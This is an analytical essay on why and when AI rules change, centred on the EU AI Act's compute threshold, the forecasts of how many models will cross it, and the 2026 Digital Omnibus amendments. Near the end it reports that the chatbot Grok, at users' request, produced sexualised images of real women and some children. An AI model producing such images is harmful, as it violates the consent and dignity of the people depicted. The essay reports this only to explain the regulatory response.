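# When and why AI regulation changes: incidents, scheduled reviews and delay

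## What changes in an AI rule, and what can set the change off

AI regulation consists of binding rules on how companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence systems. Most of these rules are only a few years old, and lawmakers have already begun rewriting them. How easily a rule can be changed depends a good deal on which law contains it. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on providers of AI models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, can change that figure on its own. Changing the same figure in a United States federal statute would require the House and the Senate to pass identical text and the president to sign it, or two thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

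The Commission would change the threshold through a delegated act, which lets it amend parts of an EU law itself unless the European Parliament or the Council (the national ministers) objects. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) restates that either body has three months to object, can add three more, and can withdraw the power at any time. The main difference from the US is that the new threshold becomes law if Parliament and Council do nothing, whereas Congress has to act to change the old one. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* also obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary for it to "reflect the state of the art".

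### Four kinds of rule change

A rule change is a binding change to whom a rule covers (scope), what they must do (duty) or when they must start (date), or a repeal of the rule. The Digital Omnibus, which the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) describes as the first substantive amendment to the AI Act, changed scope, duty and date. It took industrial machinery out of the Act's own high-risk requirements and left it to machinery law. It replaced an obligation to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker one to take measures that support their learning. It also postponed the high-risk requirements for stand-alone uses such as hiring and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

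That last change concerns the application date, the day a duty in an enacted law becomes binding, often years after the law enters into force. A company that would have owed a duty in August 2026 is free of it for sixteen months, even though a new date can look like a minor administrative change.

The clearest example of repeal is US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Pre-emption, where a federal measure blocks or overrides state law, is close to repeal because the state law remains on the books but is no longer binding.

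The definition excludes guidance, voluntary accords and official inquiries. These may well change what companies do, sometimes more than an amendment would, but they create no new legal duty, so they need to be counted separately.

### What training compute measures

Several of these rules use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which extra duties apply to a model or its developer. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, stress that the measure is a total and not a speed. In their example, an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion of these operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 5,000 of these chips would need between ten and eleven weeks to reach 10^25 FLOP. Real training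 runs would take longer because they do not keep chips at peak speed.

People disagree about what to count in the total. The AI Act's recitals (the numbered reasons that precede an EU law's articles) include pre-training, which is the large initial run, as well as the generation of synthetic data and later fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% in the cases they knew of in 2024. Counting it would also require a new measurement for each version of a model, because many companies fine-tune the same one.

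Legislators care about compute only as a sign of what a model can do and the harm that might follow. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), people often learn of a capability only after training, or even after release. Compute can be known sooner. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to the AI Act's reasoning that training takes considerable planning, so a developer should know in advance that it will cross the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler add that compute is inexpensive to calculate, that a developer cannot easily reduce it without getting a worse model, and that a cloud provider can verify it without seeing the model's design. Compute also tracks cost, which keeps most small firms below the threshold. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives the aim as capturing "the most advanced models".

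A weakness of compute thresholds is that they measure risk only indirectly. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to make the model more capable, and more capable models tend to be riskier. Heim and Koessler accept that all of these links are loose, so they would use a threshold only as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and base most decisions about safeguards on tests of the model itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) reaches much the same position, describing compute as "a very imperfect proxy" for risk. The AI Act fits this fairly well. A model above its 10^25 threshold is presumed to belong in the systemic-risk category, which is for the most capable general-purpose models, and the Commission can also place a model there by decision, whatever its compute.

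The meaning of a fixed compute threshold also changes over time, even if its text stays the same. As algorithms improve, developers can reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But cheaper chips allow smaller firms to exceed it, and experience may show that models just above it are harmless. Both are reasons to raise it. A model can also do more without extra training if it uses more compute for inference, the processing it does to answer a request. Yet Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that every threshold he surveyed applies only to training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute as a better, though still imperfect, guide to capability. Legislators who choose a fixed number will therefore have to revise it, probably more than once.

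### What can set a change off

A trigger is an event or date without which a rule change would not have happened when it did. There are seven plausible triggers, three of which are dates that lawmakers set.

The mildest trigger is a review clause, which requires an authority to reassess a rule by a set date but usually not to change it. The European Commission's text of *Article 112* requires the Commission to consider once a year whether to amend the AI Act's lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, and to report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029. The Commission must attach a proposal to that report only "where appropriate". The article does not mention the 10^25 threshold.

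A sunset clause has more force than a review clause, because the rule expires on a set date unless lawmakers renew it, whereas a rule under a review clause stays in place if they do nothing. Congress passed the federal ban on assault weapons in 1994 with a ten-year limit, and the ban lapsed in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. The Commission's power to change the compute threshold runs for five years from August 2024, but it renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, so it does not work like a sunset clause.

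An approaching application date can also set off a change. Companies that tolerated a distant duty start to lobby when it is months away, and officials discover that the technical standards or the supervising authorities are not ready.

The other four triggers are unscheduled. The most obvious is an incident, such as a death, a hack or a scandal. A change of government can also undo a rule, even if the technology hasn't changed. Executive orders are especially vulnerable because the next president can revoke them with a signature. Legislators may copy another jurisdiction's rule, and the two rules then often share wording or a number. Finally, evasion can prompt a regulator to change a threshold, for instance when a chipmaker designs a product to fall just under an export limit.

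Evasion is easy to confuse with technology developing faster than a rule. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Commission modelled its April 2021 proposal on product-safety law, which assumes that a product has a specific purpose. General-purpose models have no specific purpose and risked falling outside the scheme, so negotiators added new provisions while they were still working on it. The gap in the draft is not evidence that developers had built their models to avoid the rules.

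### Policy windows and focusing events

The American political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of why an idea can suddenly become law after years without action. His 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which Schiff (2023) summarises in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, describes three largely independent streams of activity. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists work on solutions and discard those that are unworkable, too expensive or at odds with prevailing values. The third is political, and consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups and the make-up of the government. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready-made solution and political will coincide, and someone then has to join them before it closes. On this account, an incident may not lead to a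 new law if no solution has already been drafted. Schiff's own study of 63 US federal AI documents from 2016 to 2020 found a similar pattern over several years, with officials widely mentioning ethical concerns but often failing to turn them into specific policies.

Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, defined a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997) as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, concentrates that harm on a particular place or group, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. The last condition matters because officials and industry then have no head start in managing the story, and groups that already wanted change can use the event to press for it. A large hack fits this definition well, but harm that builds up over months of private conversation with a chatbot does not. On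 a conference panel reported in *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026), Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute observed that action on social media had to wait for whistleblowers and internal studies, and he expected one-to-one exchanges with AI models to be harder still. The size of an event may also matter less than one would think. Simon MacDougall, who introduced the panel, said that "it's not always the biggest event that drives new regulation".

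### Testing a claimed trigger

Something alarming precedes almost every new law, so a sequence of dates proves little. Four questions help to separate a trigger from a coincidence:

1. Did lawmakers draft the measure before the supposed trigger?
2. Do they name the trigger in official texts?
3. Does the content of the measure answer it?
4. Would the change have come at about that date anyway?

Even if the answer to the first question is yes, the event may still have played a part. If Kingdon is right, we should expect to find a finished draft. The event may explain the law's date, but hardly the parts already written.

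Official reasons are useful but weak evidence of why a rule changed, because legislators can cite whatever reads well and often cite several things at once. The Digital Omnibus, for example, added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. Its recitals justify the ban by the spread of such tools, but also mention the Commission's duty to keep the list of banned practices under review. The wording alone doesn't show whether the harm or the review clause led to the ban. The third question helps somewhat, because the ban clearly addresses the harm, whereas a yearly review could have led to almost any amendment or to none.

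The same Omnibus shows why the test has to be applied to each change separately and not to each act, since one act can contain both a change prompted by an incident and a change prompted by a deadline. Postponing the high-risk duties does nothing about intimate images. The reasons given for the postponement in the recitals are late standards and the late establishment of national authorities, and the reason given for the law's urgent entry into force is the "imminent general application" of the AI Act. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were originally due to apply.

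The fourth question is whether the event meets the definition of a trigger, and the other three supply evidence for answering it. It is also the hardest, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the event. A date already fixed in law helps, as does comparison with a similar jurisdiction that had the same draft but no incident. Without such evidence, an event should count only as a possible trigger.

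### Three lags

A law can be slow to arrive even when the political reaction is quick, so timing should be measured separately. There are three lags to measure: from trigger to proposal, from proposal to adoption, and from adoption to application. The AI Act took about 38 months to go from proposal to adoption, from April 2021 to June 2024. Most of its provisions were due to apply almost 26 months after adoption, but the Omnibus has extended that lag to almost 42 months for stand-alone high-risk systems.

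The first lag is usually the most open to dispute, since it depends on which event one accepts as the trigger. When the trigger is a deadline, the proposal comes before it, and the gap is the time lawmakers left themselves.

Each lag also has a cost of delay, the loss a group bears for each period in which a rule is not adopted, not updated or not settled. The group can differ from one lag to the next. People exposed to a harm bear the loss while a proposal waits for votes. When an application date is changed late, companies that had already prepared for the old date bear part of the loss.

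## The European Union's compute threshold

The European Commission has had the power to change the AI Act's compute threshold since August 2024, and the Act obliges it to do so when technology makes a change necessary. But the Commission's consolidated text of the Act, current to 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, a number that dates from 2023. A lack of votes cannot explain this, because the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which needs no vote in favour from Parliament or the Council.

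### How a model comes under the systemic-risk rules

A model can enter the systemic-risk category under Article 51 in two ways. The first is by having "high impact capabilities", which, as Heim and Koessler note, the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The second is by designation from the Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent to those of models in the first group. Annex XIII lists the criteria for that judgment, including the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quantity and quality of the training data, and the number of users.

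Under the first route, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to qualify, so the duties start without anyone having to test it first. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

The European Commission's *Article 52* gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model crosses the compute threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the provider can't prove this, the model stays in the systemic-risk category. Providers of designated models can ask for a reassessment after six months if they have new reasons, and again six months after each refusal. Article 52 gives no such right to providers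 whose models entered the category through the compute threshold.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Digital Omnibus postponed many high-risk duties, but the National Law Review notes that it left the duties for general-purpose models on their original timetable.

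### How the Commission can move the threshold

To change the threshold, the Commission first consults experts from every member state. It then adopts a delegated act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time, which starts an objection period of three to six months. Under Article 97, the act can enter into force sooner if both bodies confirm they will not object. The article sets no time limit on the Commission's preparation.

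Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to update the threshold "when necessary". Pinsent Masons reads this as a statutory duty, and the word "shall" supports that reading. But the article sets no date by which the Commission must decide whether an update is necessary, so someone who thinks the threshold is out of date cannot point to a missed deadline.

Article 51 also doesn't make clear which way the threshold should move. Its two examples of relevant developments can support moving it in opposite directions. Heim and Koessler point out that more efficient hardware doesn't change what a model trained with 10^25 operations can do, and they suspect that the drafters may have misunderstood this. They also criticise the article for leaving out better knowledge of which models are dangerous and society's ability to cope with them, both of which bear on risk.

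The European Commission could update the threshold by adjusting its value or introducing additional thresholds, both of which it mentions in its published answers to questions about the Act. It can also issue guidelines on how it interprets the rules, as it did on 18 July 2025, but guidelines cannot replace a number in the Act itself. In *EU Commission* (2025), which compares those guidelines with an earlier working paper, the law firm Orrick expects them to keep changing as the technology does.

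### Which review dates cover the threshold

The AI Act contains several dates by which the Commission must reassess something. Hardly any of them concern the compute threshold.

| Provision | Deadline | What the Commission must examine | Does it cover the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 112(1) | Every year | The lists of high-risk uses and banned practices | No |
| Article 112(2) | 2 August 2028, then every four years | The headings of the high-risk list, the transparency duties, and supervision and governance | No |
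| Article 97(2) | About 1 November 2028 | Its delegated powers | Indirectly, since one of them is the power to change the threshold |
| Article 112(3) | 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act | Only as part of the whole |
| Article 51(3) | None | Whether the threshold reflects the state of the art | Yes |

The yearly reviews are the most frequent, and the first two were due in August 2025 and August 2026. Article 112 requires the European Commission to send the findings to Parliament and the Council. The Commission doesn't have to publish them, although it must publish its report on the whole Act. It is unclear whether the Commission published either of the first two reviews.

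Article 97 requires the first scheduled report that covers the power to change the threshold. The Commission must write it at least nine months before the five-year delegation ends, so by about the start of November 2028. The report covers the delegation as a whole, and the Commission could complete it without saying whether 10^25 is still the right number. Article 112 also requires the Commission to propose amendments "if necessary" in response to developments in technology, again without setting a date.

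### The attempt at an update

By mid-2025 the Commission was under pressure to change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission planned to brief member states at a meeting of the European AI Board on 18 September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who has often warned about the risks of advanced AI, also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebuttal. The governments and the experts did not necessarily agree on the new number or on what should follow from crossing it.

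The Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification of EU digital rules because it could change the number on its own through a delegated act. This was reasonable at the time, but it probably meant the update missed its best chance. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act had to pass before August 2026, and they did, while a separate delegated act had no such deadline. The amendments rewrote parts of Article 97, but only to add two delegated powers unrelated to the threshold.

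In February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, though a review does not commit the Commission to changing the threshold. The news service MLex saw the note, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarised it. The first item on the list was an act on the procedure for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The note put the criteria for systemic risk, presumably those in Annex XIII, among the items to set aside, but LexisNexis adds that it was uncertain whether this ruled out adopting them in 2026.

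Two months later there was still no commitment to change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that experts and governments had urged an update and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Judging by the July text, the old threshold was still in place when the enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. Because of the objection period, it could change before the end of 2026 only if the Commission had notified an act by the end of September, or if Parliament and the Council both cleared a later act early.

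So an approaching application date helped to bring about the postponement of the high-risk duties but did not lead to a new threshold. One likely reason is that inaction has different consequences in the two cases. Without a postponement, companies would have faced high-risk duties before the technical standards were ready. If the threshold stays where it is, the rules still work, and the main effect is that they cover more models. Delay then burdens developers who would be exempt under a higher threshold, as well as the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. If the threshold should be lower, delay leaves in place a gap in the rules, and dangerous models below the threshold might harm people.

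### How quickly a fixed number ages

The training compute of the largest models has grown by a factor of about four or five a year. If it grows by a factor *g* each year, it takes log *k* / log *g* years to grow by a factor *k*. With fivefold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months, and compute grows by a factor of 5^4 = 625 over four years. With fourfold growth, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, and the four-year factor is 256.

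Four years is slightly less than the time between the Act's entry into force and the report due under Article 97. Even the objection period matters at these rates. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it grows by a factor of 1.5 in three months and 2.2 in six. A Commission that wanted the threshold to match the largest models would therefore have to set it well above the compute used to train those that existed when it drafted the delegated act.

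Actual growth is less regular than this. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) uses data in which the largest model of 2023 was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, and the largest of 2024 was OpenAI's GPT-4o, at only 3.8 × 10^25. Developers do not always release a bigger model each year, and the figures are often estimates made by people outside the companies. The formula gives a sense of scale but shouldn't be used to set a threshold years ahead.

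### How many models will cross it

The number of models a regulator has to supervise matters more to it than the size of the largest one. Kumar and Manning tried to forecast that number. They first projected that the total compute available for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. To get this figure, they averaged a published forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, giving the forecast three times as much weight. They assumed that 40% of the total would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

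Kumar and Manning then divided the training compute among models of different sizes, using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varying assumptions, which gave a median and a 90% interval for the cumulative figure in each year.

| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
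|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The median forecast for the number of new models above 10^25 also rises each year, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. If the forecast is about right, the AI Office will gain more models to supervise in 2028 alone than had crossed the threshold by the end of 2025.

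Early counts are compatible with the forecast. The research institute Epoch AI, whose database Kumar and Manning used, counted 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024 and 30 by April 2025, six of which had appeared in the previous two months. If releases had continued at three a month, the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, which is above the median forecast of 45 but inside the interval. Epoch also knew of two models above 10^26 in April 2025, against a median forecast of seven by the end of that year. However, two months of releases are a small sample and weak evidence about 2028.

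Kumar and Manning also applied their method to the years 2020–2023 and found that every observed count fell inside their intervals. They treat this as considerable evidence for the forecast, but it seems weaker to me as a test of prediction, because they had fitted the model to data from those years.

The forecast also differs from the number of models that the AI Act will cover. Epoch's database includes only notable models, so the true total above 10^25 may be higher. Companies that modify someone else's model may also have duties under the Act. But the Act doesn't apply to models available only outside the EU, such as some Chinese ones, and it may not cover every image or video generator.

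Raising the threshold tenfold, from 10^25 to 10^26, would reduce the number of models above it to roughly what it was two years before. The median count above 10^26 is 24 at the end of 2026, 47 at the end of 2027 and 81 at the end of 2028, while the counts above 10^25 two years earlier are 23, 45 and 77. The Commission would therefore have to repeat the increase about every two years to keep the number steady.

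### Raising the threshold or keeping it

The legal case for a higher threshold rests on the category's purpose, which is to identify the most advanced models. That description is hard to apply to 77 models, let alone 165. If the Act refers to whichever models are at the frontier at any given time, as Heim and Koessler argue, the threshold has to move with the frontier. They reason that drafters who meant the frontier of a particular year would have named the year.

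The main objection is that a model does not become safer because a competitor trains a larger one. If 10^25 operations were enough to cause concern in 2023, they should cause at least as much now that algorithms are better. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Extra inference compute, which the threshold ignores, can also make a model more capable. These points favour keeping the threshold or even lowering it.

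Heim and Koessler partly answer this objection by arguing that gains in algorithmic efficiency set only an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. Both attackers and defenders can use AI, and institutions may become better at handling misuse, so the same capability could pose less risk later. They may be right, but that depends on how well society adapts, which compute figures don't measure.

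Uncertainty about a possible update weakens the legal-certainty argument for keeping the threshold at 10^25. Since mid-2025, developers have known that the Commission was considering an update, but not the new number or its date. Frequent changes would be a nuisance to developers planning a large training run, but a firm decision to keep or change the threshold would be easier to plan around than this uncertainty.

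Mistakes are also easier to correct when the threshold is too low than when it is too high, which favours a fairly low one. With a threshold that is too low, the Commission at least learns about the model, and the provider can try to show that it is harmless. If the threshold is too high, the Commission may have to discover a dangerous model itself and then designate it, using criteria whose revision it had apparently set aside in February 2026. However, the Act treats rebuttal as exceptional, and case-by-case exemptions would take up a lot of staff time if dozens of providers asked for them.

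Heim and Koessler suggest reducing that burden through the codes of practice, which spell out how providers can meet their duties. The codes could call for stronger safeguards only where tests show that a model needs them. The Commission could then keep a low threshold for notification and testing without demanding the same precautions for every model above it. This looks better than simply raising the threshold to 10^26, provided that the AI Office has enough staff to read what it receives.

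### Fixed and self-adjusting thresholds

A legislator could also avoid repeated updates by writing a formula into the law. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that tracks the largest amount of compute used to train any model, or a tenth of that amount. Kumar and Manning propose a practical version, in which the regulator fixes the reference model at the start of each three-month period and applies the resulting threshold to models trained during it.

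If the EU had adopted the one-tenth rule in 2023, with Gemini Ultra as the reference, the threshold would have started at 5 × 10^24 operations, half the number in the Act. It would have passed 10^25 once a developer released a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, which had happened by April 2025 according to Epoch's count. The rule would have started out stricter than the Act and later become more lenient without needing a delegated act.

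Such a rule would also keep the regulator's workload fairly stable. For 2025 to 2028, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest. But the intervals are wide, from 6 to 35 over the period, and the method was less accurate for some past years. For 2021, it gave a median of 9 models, when the real number was 19.

The formula has disadvantages for developers and for safety. A company's duties would depend on the size of a rival's training run, which the rival may not disclose, so the regulator would need reliable figures from the largest developers. Fixing the reference every three months helps with planning, but a training run can last longer than that. A model just above the threshold could be followed by an equally capable one that falls below it only because another company had released something bigger. Kumar and Manning accept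 that the choice depends on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier.

If both matter, a formula alone won't be enough. Heim and Koessler would let regulators adjust even a self-adjusting threshold as they learn more about the risks. The Commission would still have decisions to make, but if it delayed them, the threshold would keep pace with the largest models instead of staying at a number from 2023.

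## The European Union's 2026 amendments to the AI Act

Parliament and the Council amended much of the AI Act in 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, but left the compute threshold unchanged. The amendments came three years before the Commission's first evaluation of the whole Act is due. They postponed the high-risk duties and banned AI-generated intimate images. These two changes need separate explanations, because the Commission had proposed only the postponement.

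### Eight months from proposal to law

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus |
| March 2026 | Parliament and the Council settle their negotiating positions |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves the text |
| 29 June 2026 | The Council approves it |
| 8 July 2026 | Both institutions sign it |
| 27 July 2026 | It enters into force |
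| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the high-risk duties for stand-alone uses |

The Omnibus passed in less than eight months, compared with about 38 months for the original Act. Legislators had little choice about the pace, because a proposal to postpone a law doesn't suspend it. If the talks had failed, the high-risk duties would have started on 2 August.

Companies therefore had to keep preparing for a deadline that would probably move. VinciWorks' *The Digital Omnibus isn't a way to just buy time* reports a negotiator's warning that a delay without certainty of new rules could worsen the confusion. According to the website AI Brief (2026), the provisional agreement was reached only on 7 May, less than three months before the deadline, and both institutions still had to vote on it.

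### Why the high-risk duties were not ready

The Act has two groups of high-risk systems. One is stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification. The other is AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. Providers of both must manage risks, control the quality of their data, document the system and allow for human oversight.

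The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves much of the detail to technical standards written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. Without a standard, the provider has to show separately that it meets each requirement, which is possible but costs more, and two companies may interpret the same requirement differently.

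The Commission's November 2025 proposal cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities, and the final recitals repeat both reasons. The proposal also cited delays in designating the bodies that check certain systems before sale. VinciWorks adds that the Commission was late with guidance on how to recognise a high-risk system. That guidance was not due until February 2026, so its lateness can't have prompted the proposal, but it strengthened the case for a delay during the negotiations.

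The Commission held three consultations in spring 2025, which drew 718 responses, and a call for evidence that closed on 14 October and drew another 513. Five weeks later, it published the proposal without an impact assessment. It explained that the amendments were technical and left no policy options to compare meaningfully. This is hard to accept because there were options, such as whether the start date should be fixed or conditional, and Parliament and the Council later chose differently from the Commission.

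The Commission estimated that the whole proposal might save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. It expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the amendments did not change the Act's scope or substantive requirements. But people whom a hiring system wrongly rejects during the sixteen-month delay lose protection they would otherwise have had. The Commission's explanatory memorandum does not estimate that loss.

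### The campaign for a pause

Concerns about the burden on companies added to the pressure from late standards. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause on both the high-risk duties and the duties for general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause.

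Four months later the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties. The explanatory memorandum begins with the Commission's programme to strengthen competitiveness and reduce regulatory burdens, and only then discusses the missing standards. This order is weak evidence that the campaign mattered. The standards were late, and a Commission with no interest in competitiveness would have faced the same problem.

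Other parts of the Omnibus are harder to attribute to late standards, because they concern duties that don't depend on a technical standard. The Commission proposed to end companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and to have governments encourage this understanding instead. It also proposed to abolish a registration duty for providers who conclude that their system is not high-risk even though it is used in a high-risk area.

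Parliament and the Council accepted only part of this. They kept a weaker training duty for companies and shortened the registration form instead of abolishing it. They also went further than the Commission by adding the exemption for industrial machinery. The Commission's proposal did not amend machinery law.

### Why the dates are fixed

The Commission had proposed that the duties start only after it decided that enough standards, specifications or guidelines were available. They would have applied six months after that decision for stand-alone uses and twelve months after it for products. If the decision never came, they would have started anyway on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for products.

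Parliament and the Council dropped the mechanism and kept the two final dates. This delays the duties for stand-alone uses by sixteen months and those for products, originally due in August 2027, by twelve. Parliament and the Council refer in the recitals to legal certainty and the need to avoid further delays, and tell the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time.

The argument from certainty is a good one, because under the Commission's plan a company might have had only six months' notice before its duties started. The Commission would also have had to judge whether the available material was good enough, and any company that disagreed would have had a reason to challenge the decision. Since companies help write technical standards, some would have had an interest in slow progress, at least until the final date.

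Under the proposal, the Commission could have brought the duties for stand-alone uses forward by deciding before 2 June 2027 that the standards were ready. With fixed dates, the duties can't start early even if CEN and CENELEC finish well ahead of time. The fixed date for these uses is the latest one the proposal allowed, so companies know when the duties will start, but people affected by these systems can't benefit from an earlier start.

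With fixed dates, the duties also apply even if the standards are not ready. Some of the new deadlines are tight. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, which is only three months before the first high-risk duties apply. If the main standards are still missing by then, companies will know that the argument they had in 2025 won a postponement, and they will be able to make it again.

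### Objections from both sides

Consumer and rights groups objected to reopening the law at all. Agustín Reyna, head of the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Euronews (2025) that the proposal was deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by AlgorithmWatch and other European organisations, argues that the Commission should have supported the existing Act with guidance, money, enforcement and timely standards.

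The Commission responds to the first complaint by arguing that smaller companies gain most, since compliance is a greater burden for them. The Omnibus extends simpler documentation and lower maximum fines to firms that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise. But the postponement applies to companies of every size, so it also helps large companies that sell hiring or credit software.

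AlgorithmWatch's alternative would have been better if the Commission had pursued it in 2024. By November 2025, it was probably too late to finish the standards and give companies time to apply them before August 2026. The Commission was partly responsible for the lack of time, so the objection is fair criticism of how the EU reached that point, but less useful as advice on what to do next.

The Act exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. According to the recitals, this exemption covers a type and model, not only the individual units sold before that date. A company that lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027 can therefore keep selling that system for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

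The original Act also contained this exemption, but the Omnibus makes it more valuable by giving companies sixteen more months to bring stand-alone systems to market under it. Companies have an incentive to release a system shortly before the deadline and then avoid changing it.

The exemption doesn't cover banned practices, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Data protection and discrimination law still apply. Perhaps most importantly, a significant change in design ends the exemption, and few software companies want to leave a product unchanged for long. The effect of this limit depends on what counts as a significant change. If retraining a model on new data doesn't count, the exemption could last for most of a product's commercial life.

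Critics on the other side thought the Omnibus changed too little. One group quoted by Euronews complained that the Commission had not used it to raise the compute threshold. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's main problems lie in its design. She doubts that one set of standards can work for fields as different as healthcare, policing and education. She also says too few organisations are qualified to assess AI systems under several laws at once. She thinks a provider that lacked a standard in 2026 may still lack it when the new deadline arrives.

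Parliament and the Council did make some changes of the kind Raposo wants. They narrowed the definition of a safety component, so software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts. The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, and the Act's overlapping requirements can then stop applying. Raposo acknowledges the attempt to reduce duplicate assessments but expects little from it until there are enough qualified assessors. Her criticism seems right about the standards but is less convincing as an argument against the postponement, because redesigning the high-risk rules before August 2026 would have been much harder than moving their start date.

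### The ban on intimate images

Raposo makes an exception for the new ban on "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic nude. She calls it a good rule that closes a real gap. The Commission's November proposal did not include the ban, and the Act's list of banned practices did not specifically mention such apps at that time.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Over the following days Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children, which X displayed publicly. On 5 January 2026 a Commission spokesman condemned the images as illegal. On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

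By March, both Parliament and the Council had added a ban to their versions of the Omnibus. The ban in their final text covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has given explicit consent. A separate provision covers child sexual abuse material.

A company breaks the rule by marketing a system in either of two cases:

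- The system is intended to make such material.
- The material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works, and the company has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it and to correct reported misuse.

The second case matters for Grok because nobody markets a general chatbot as a tool for undressing people. A ban limited to a system's intended purpose would have covered the specialised apps but not Grok, which had caused the scandal. The recitals list measures a company could take, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering its output. A company can still develop a model that is technically capable of making such images. Users break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material.

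The ban does not cover all the images that caused the scandal, though. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis or underwear, and the recitals exclude realistic images of partial nudity that reveal no intimate parts and show no sexual activity. Women depicted this way may have claims under other laws, but the new ban will often not help them.

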